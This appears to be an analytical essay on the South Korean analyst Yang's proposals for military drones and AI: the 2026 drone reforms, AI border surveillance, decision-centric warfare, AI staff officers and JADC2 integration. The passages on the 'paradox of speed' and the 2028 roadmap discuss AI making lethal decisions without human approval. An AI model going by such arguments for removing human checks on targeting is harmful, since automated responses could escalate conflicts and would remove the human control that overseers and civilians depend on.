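The government defends breaking up the command on military grounds, according to *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* (Bahk, 2026). Officials told Bahk that Ukraine began with dedicated drone units and gradually moved drones into divisions, brigades and battalions. In South Korea, the services had mostly used drones for reconnaissance while the command concentrated on strikes. Each service that takes over the command's units will now do both. Shin Jong-woo of the Korea Defense Security Forum, where Yang once directed a center, said this made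 military sense (Bahk, 2026).

Yang's other arguments support the same conclusion. If squads are to use drones like ammunition, a central command cannot launch them. He has a stronger case for keeping a central body to develop doctrine and speed up purchases.

### What the 2026 reforms changed

On June 4 the government announced a national drone strategy that would create about 2 trillion won of public demand over five years, with a coordinating office under the prime minister. Jeong (2026) reported this in *앞으로 5년 동안 2조원 규모 공공수요 드론 시장 만든다* ("A 2-trillion-won public drone market over the next five years"). Yang had called the task force behind the strategy a positive sign. Two weeks after the announcement, he wrote that deciding where and how to use the drones mattered more. He wanted the military to stop thinking of drones mainly as surveillance tools and to adopt a doctrine for using cheap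 one-way attack drones as ammunition.

The Ministry of National Defense took a step toward this on June 26, when it announced that the military would have 110,000 drones by 2029 and that it would buy more than 20,000 cheap, expendable ones. It also wants to speed up K-LUCAS, a South Korean version of the cheap long-range attack drone the United States copied from the Shahed.

According to Liu, more than half of the 110,000 drones will be for training. Yang says Ukraine obtained about four million drones in 2025, or roughly 11,000 a day. At that rate, 20,000 expendable drones would last less than two days. South Korea does not need stocks as large as Ukraine's in peacetime, but it would need factories that could increase production quickly, and the announced targets count only drones delivered.

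Liu reports that the budget for drones and counter-drone systems will grow from about 670 billion won to 800 billion in 2027, and the budget for AI and manned-unmanned teaming from 497 billion to 773 billion. Each is only about 1 percent of the 73.3 trillion won defense budget.

The ministry now largely agrees with Yang on procurement. An official said in June that the current system was too rigid for technologies that change within weeks, and that the military should field equipment first and keep improving it. In November the ministry was still pursuing a separate law for this, along with a certification scheme, modeled on the American Blue UAS program, that would let the military buy approved commercial drones faster.

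The Defense Drone Agency, which replaced the command on November 1, will help with testing and certification. It has 100 staff, down from about 280, and commands no combat units. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still make the final decisions on requirements, and the existing procurement agency still signs the contracts. The defense reporter Oh (2026) notes in *드론본부가 '옥상옥' 되는 순간, 드론전은 진다* ("If the drone headquarters becomes a redundant layer, we lose the drone war") that the reorganization has only minor costs, such as new signs and changes to office space.

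Ahn has also promised to use only South Korean parts. That addresses Yang's complaint about dependence on China but goes further than he recommends. He thinks South Korea cannot build a complete supply chain alone and wants to share production with the United States and Japan. The promise will be hard to keep because South Korean firms make only a small share of the flight controllers, batteries, motors and communications modules, according to Liu. Reliability is another problem. In August, a South Korean one-way attack drone crashed into the sea after takeoff twice in a row in launches from the amphibious ship Marado. Experts quoted in Hwang's *S. Korea launches Defense Drone Headquarters* (2026) said production capacity still had to catch up with military goals.

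The Army has done more to address Yang's 2020 complaint that the services ran too few experiments. Under Army TIGER+, an expanded version of Army TIGER, it created an unmanned combat unit in January 2026 and the test squad in July. It now tests new equipment in field conditions during development and is working on a common network for drones, robots and sensors, starting with small units, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026).

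The October exercise involved 85 systems, some of them prototypes. Drones and unmanned vehicles went into a minefield ahead of the troops, a laser shot down a drone, and soldiers got out of their vehicles to take the final position. This was closer to the trials Yang had asked for than the drone light shows he mocked in 2024, but it was still a demonstration against a simulated enemy. Neither Bahk nor The Straits Times mentions any attempt to jam the Army's own links. Such an attempt would have tested the resilience that Yang considers most important.

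Yang does not appear to have commented publicly on the June overhaul or the new agency. His English summary of the May brief came out on July 3, a week after the overhaul, and repeats his criticisms without mentioning the overhaul. Shin disagrees with Yang about the command but is just as critical of procurement. He told Bahk that the process "takes far too long" and that the military keeps trying to fit drones with expensive systems.

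## What role does Yang want AI to have in surveillance and command?

Yang wants AI to find targets, sort information and suggest options, and people to make the decisions. He started from a problem he described in 2020, a lack of surveillance, or "eyes and ears". A small force, he wrote, can beat a larger one only if it knows in advance when and where the enemy is coming. He noted that the US military had merged its command networks with its intelligence and surveillance for this reason.

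AI is supposed to help at several points in surveillance and command. Cameras and drones produce more video than soldiers can watch, so software picks out the people and vehicles. A network combines those sightings with reports from radar and other sensors. A decision aid then ranks the targets and suggests which unit should respond. Each step saves time, but mistakes carry forward. If the software mistakes a truck for a missile launcher, the decision aid will recommend attacking it.

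### Watching the border

Yang calls surveillance the "logical starting point" for military AI. It is also the easiest use to defend, because a soldier can check what the software has flagged before anyone acts. AI already analyzes footage for front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division, according to *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (2026) by Choi, a KIDA researcher who has advised the defense ministry.

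The ministry's plan to leave only 6,000 soldiers at the guard posts by 2040 would rely on AI far more heavily. In April 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, then defense minister, described the same policy without giving numbers, The Korea Times reported. He wanted fewer soldiers on front-line guard duty, more AI surveillance, and mobile units to respond to alarms. By October the Army was planning special brigades to guard the border, according to *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* (Hwang, 2026).

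The DMZ is about 250 kilometers long, so 6,000 soldiers come to 24 per kilometer, or eight at a time if they work in three shifts. They would also have to check false alarms, of which there would be 100 a night if the system examined 10,000 moving objects and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them. In a war, the cameras would be as exposed as the guard posts, which Yang expects North Korean drones to attack early.

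Choi thinks AI monitoring could make the border safer by reducing false alerts that might provoke a retaliatory strike. It could also show whether both Koreas were keeping an agreement, without intrusive inspections. Both benefits depend on the system's accuracy, and she warns that imperfect AI could instead add to uncertainty and cause unintended escalation.

### Decision-centric warfare

Yang's fullest account of AI in command is an Asan report dated December 2022, *모자이크전을 통한 결심중심전의 미래전* ("Future war: decision-centric warfare through mosaic warfare"). Asan released it on March 22, 2023, the same month the government announced the finished basic plan. Yang was already calling future war "decision-centric", the report's main idea, in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

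Yang starts with the kill chain, the steps needed to hit a target that may soon move: find it, confirm what it is, track it, choose a weapon, attack, and check the result. South Korea uses the term for its plan to strike first, but Yang uses it in the wider American sense. He writes that the United States shortened the process from six hours in the 1999 Kosovo air campaign to about 30 minutes by 2002. The process is vulnerable because each step depends on a few expensive systems. If an enemy disables the satellite that finds the targets, the remaining steps cannot happen.

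DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has promoted mosaic warfare since 2017 as an answer to this problem. Mosaic warfare replaces the chain with a web of many smaller and cheaper units. When one is lost, another can take over its part. Commanders can also keep recombining the units so that the enemy cannot predict the next attack.

Yang sees mosaic warfare as one way to fight a decision-centric war, in which the side that decides faster and more accurately wins. Each side therefore tries to confuse or delay the other's decisions. He takes this idea from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side with the faster loop keeps changing the situation before its opponent can respond. Under an earlier American theory, network-centric warfare, connecting everyone was supposed to speed up decisions. Yang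 argues that it often slowed them down, because commanders had too much information to sort through.

His South Korean version combines observing and orienting, since the same equipment does both, and leaves three functions: see first, decide first and strike first. Drones and ground robots would supply the extra units that a shrinking military cannot staff. He suggests that sergeants and officers make up the mosaic teams while conscripts do support work. That would further strain the ranks that are already hardest to fill.

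Yang's best example is GIS Arta, software that Ukraine uses to direct artillery. It collects target locations from drones, smartphones, rangefinders and NATO radar data, then picks the weapon best placed to fire. Yang compares it to a taxi app that sends the nearest car. He says it reportedly cut the time from spotting a target to firing from 20 minutes to between 30 and 45 seconds, although his footnote says The Times gave one to two minutes. But matching guns to known targets is much simpler than running a campaign across land, sea and air, and Yang says Ukraine had achieved mosaic warfare only in a limited form.

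### An AI staff officer

Yang describes how a commander would use what he calls an "AI staff". The commander enters the mission and the estimated size of the enemy force. The software checks which units are connected, how close they are and what they can do. It then runs simulations and offers the commander several options to choose from. Small units without a human staff could get this help too.

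Yang insists that a human must make command decisions in combat. He thinks a commander wins by putting the enemy in a dilemma, which takes human creativity, and that relying on an "AI commander" could violate human rights and international norms. He also warns that the software's advice can be wrong. A simulation might rate a new tactic as unlikely to succeed when it would work because the enemy did not expect it.

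The creativity argument is the weakest of the three because it depends on what AI cannot do yet. If software became better than officers at surprising an enemy, the argument would favor handing over command. The argument from rights and norms, to which Yang gives only a sentence, would still hold because it concerns who should answer for killing people.

### Joining the American network

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US effort to link the sensors and weapons of all its military services in one network. In October 2022 Yang urged South Korea to join quickly, because its only treaty ally was preparing to fight this way. He said the two militaries could then move from interoperability to interchangeability.

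Interoperable forces can share information and fight together, and interchangeable forces can also take each other's place. For example, an American missile battery could fill a gap in a South Korean unit and take its orders through the same system. In his December report, Yang wrote that interchangeability would require shared doctrine and fully compatible equipment. He used the same Korean word for "interoperability" in October and "interchangeability" in December, so readers of both texts could easily confuse the two.

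He connected this to wartime operational control, the authority to command the combined South Korean and American forces in a war. An American general holds it now, and Choi gives 2028 as the target for transferring it to South Korea. Yang argued that a South Korean general could not really command American forces without a link to JADC2. He wrote that South Korea had not fully achieved the older network-centric stage and that each service still had its own tactical network. He wanted one network for all the services and asked the military to consider rebuilding its communications from scratch.

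Yang's technical case is strong, since a commander who cannot see where American units are or send them orders cannot command them in practice. But even with compatible equipment, Washington could refuse to let an American battery carry out a South Korean mission, and the allies would have to agree on who can approve a target that software recommends. Choi addresses this question of authority more directly. She proposes joint safeguards for AI in the Combined Forces Command, the headquarters the two countries share, so that the software does not set the pace of a conflict.

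The allies' command system for the peninsula, in use since 2015, is getting an AI upgrade that will automatically analyze the situation and support decisions. The military aims to have the upgrade working by 2029, a year after the target date for the transfer it is meant to support.

### The Iran war and the paradox of speed

Yang returned to decision speed in his May 18, 2026 column on the war between the United States and Iran. He wrote that the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, quickly disabled Iran's military without a large ground force. In his view, the advantage had moved from platforms such as tanks, jets and ships to the speed of decisions. AI shortened the time needed to analyze intelligence and to identify and rank targets. Some of the AI ran on computers close to the sensors, which made the process almost real-time.

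The war is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The United States also had much better aircraft, satellites and missiles than Iran, and Yang doesn't try to separate their effect from that of faster decisions. He had held this view since 2022 and used the war as a new example of it.

In the same column, Yang warns that as AI takes a larger part in decisions, people have less time to step in, until eventually machines are reacting to machines. He calls this the paradox of speed. Slow human judgment used to act as a safeguard because it left time to notice a mistake or call the other side. Without that delay, a local clash can grow before anyone has chosen to escalate. He says observers repeatedly raised this danger around the Strait of Hormuz, where AI-based detection was tied to automated responses, but he does not describe a case in which it happened.

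Choi reaches a similar conclusion about Korea and extends it to nuclear weapons. South Korea is adding AI to all parts of its three-axis system, partly to find and strike North Korean missiles faster. If North Korea's leaders believed the system could destroy their nuclear arsenal, and that South Korea's faster decisions left them only minutes to decide, they might use the weapons early.

### Deceived sensors and corrupted data

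Yang also warns that an enemy can paralyze a military without firing a missile, by fooling its sensors, corrupting its data or distorting its algorithms. He says GPS jamming, false data and network attacks were widespread in the Iran war.

The web he proposed in 2022 protects better against the loss of a sensor than against false sensor data. Another drone can replace one that is shot down, but if false data enters a shared network, every unit may see the same nonexistent target. Choi adds that a strike on a central hub could paralyze a networked command system, and that Seoul or Washington might mistake a limited attack of this kind for the start of a much larger one. Yang's proposals for one network across the services and for large military data stores would make such hubs more valuable targets.

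South Korea's armed forces already face frequent cyberattacks, with 9,048 in 2022 and 14,419 in 2024, according to Yang (2025) in *K 방산에 사이버공격 급증…한국군은 안녕한가* ("Cyberattacks on South Korea's arms industry are surging: is the military safe?"). These numbers do not show how many attacks succeeded, and his main worry in that column was North Korea stealing weapons designs. But hackers who can break in to copy data may also be able to change it.

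### Can decisions be both faster and controlled?

Yang wants AI to speed up decisions, but he also wants control over AI's speed. These goals are compatible if the machines save time before the human decision. If software like GIS Arta takes 45 seconds to match a target with a gun, and an officer then takes two minutes to check the result, the whole process takes 2 minutes and 45 seconds, about a seventh of the old 20 minutes.

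The officer's check now takes up nearly three quarters of the total time. Yang's theory that the faster side wins therefore weakens his own safeguard, because an army that believes it will be tempted to remove the check if the enemy does. The check is also of little use if the officer sees only the data that misled the software. It helps when the officer has time to consult a separate source, such as a different sensor or a soldier on the spot.

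One answer, which Yang doesn't propose, is to set different rules for missile defense and for strikes on North Korea. A defense against incoming missiles may have only seconds to act, and a mistake usually wastes an interceptor. A strike on a North Korean launcher or headquarters could start a nuclear war, so the delay is worth keeping there. In 2022 Yang required a human to make command decisions, but he also wanted large numbers of autonomous weapons and did not say whether a person must approve each of their attacks. In May 2026 he made control of AI's speed part of deterrence without naming any decision that a human must make.

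This matters most in the cases for which he recommended decision-centric warfare. One was a limited North Korean provocation that the South should stop quickly so that diplomats could negotiate. Automatic responses from both sides could turn such an incident into a war.

Official plans leave some of the same questions open. According to Choi, the defense ministry aims to develop an "AI Staff Officer" by 2028, which matches Yang's idea of AI as an adviser. But under the ministry's roadmap, AI would make decisions from 2028. Yang passed on that roadmap without objection two months before the date on the report in which he insists on human command. In the Army's October 2026 exercise, a battalion commander still decided whether to fire. Choi wants South Korea to lead on international safety rules, building on the summit on responsible military AI it hosted in Seoul.

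### The new AI hubs

The defense AI center that opened in 2024 is now getting regional partners. On October 12, 2026, Defense Minister Kang Shin-chul, Ahn's successor, opened the first of five planned AI hubs, according to Jhoo's *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (2026). The hub is in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, and Ajou University helps run it. Researchers there will train robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect dangerous chemicals.

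The hub planned for Yongsan, in central Seoul, will use classified military data to develop AI for command and control, which is closer to Yang's main concern. Another hub in southern Seoul will work on automatic target recognition for the Air Force, and one in Daejeon on AI agents. The fifth, in Busan, will specialize in maritime logistics.

Choi reports that the government also plans five secure sites where companies can work with anonymized military data. That would ease the data restrictions Yang has complained about. The ministry and its procurement agency quadrupled the budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and self-driving vehicles to 142.7 billion won for 2026.
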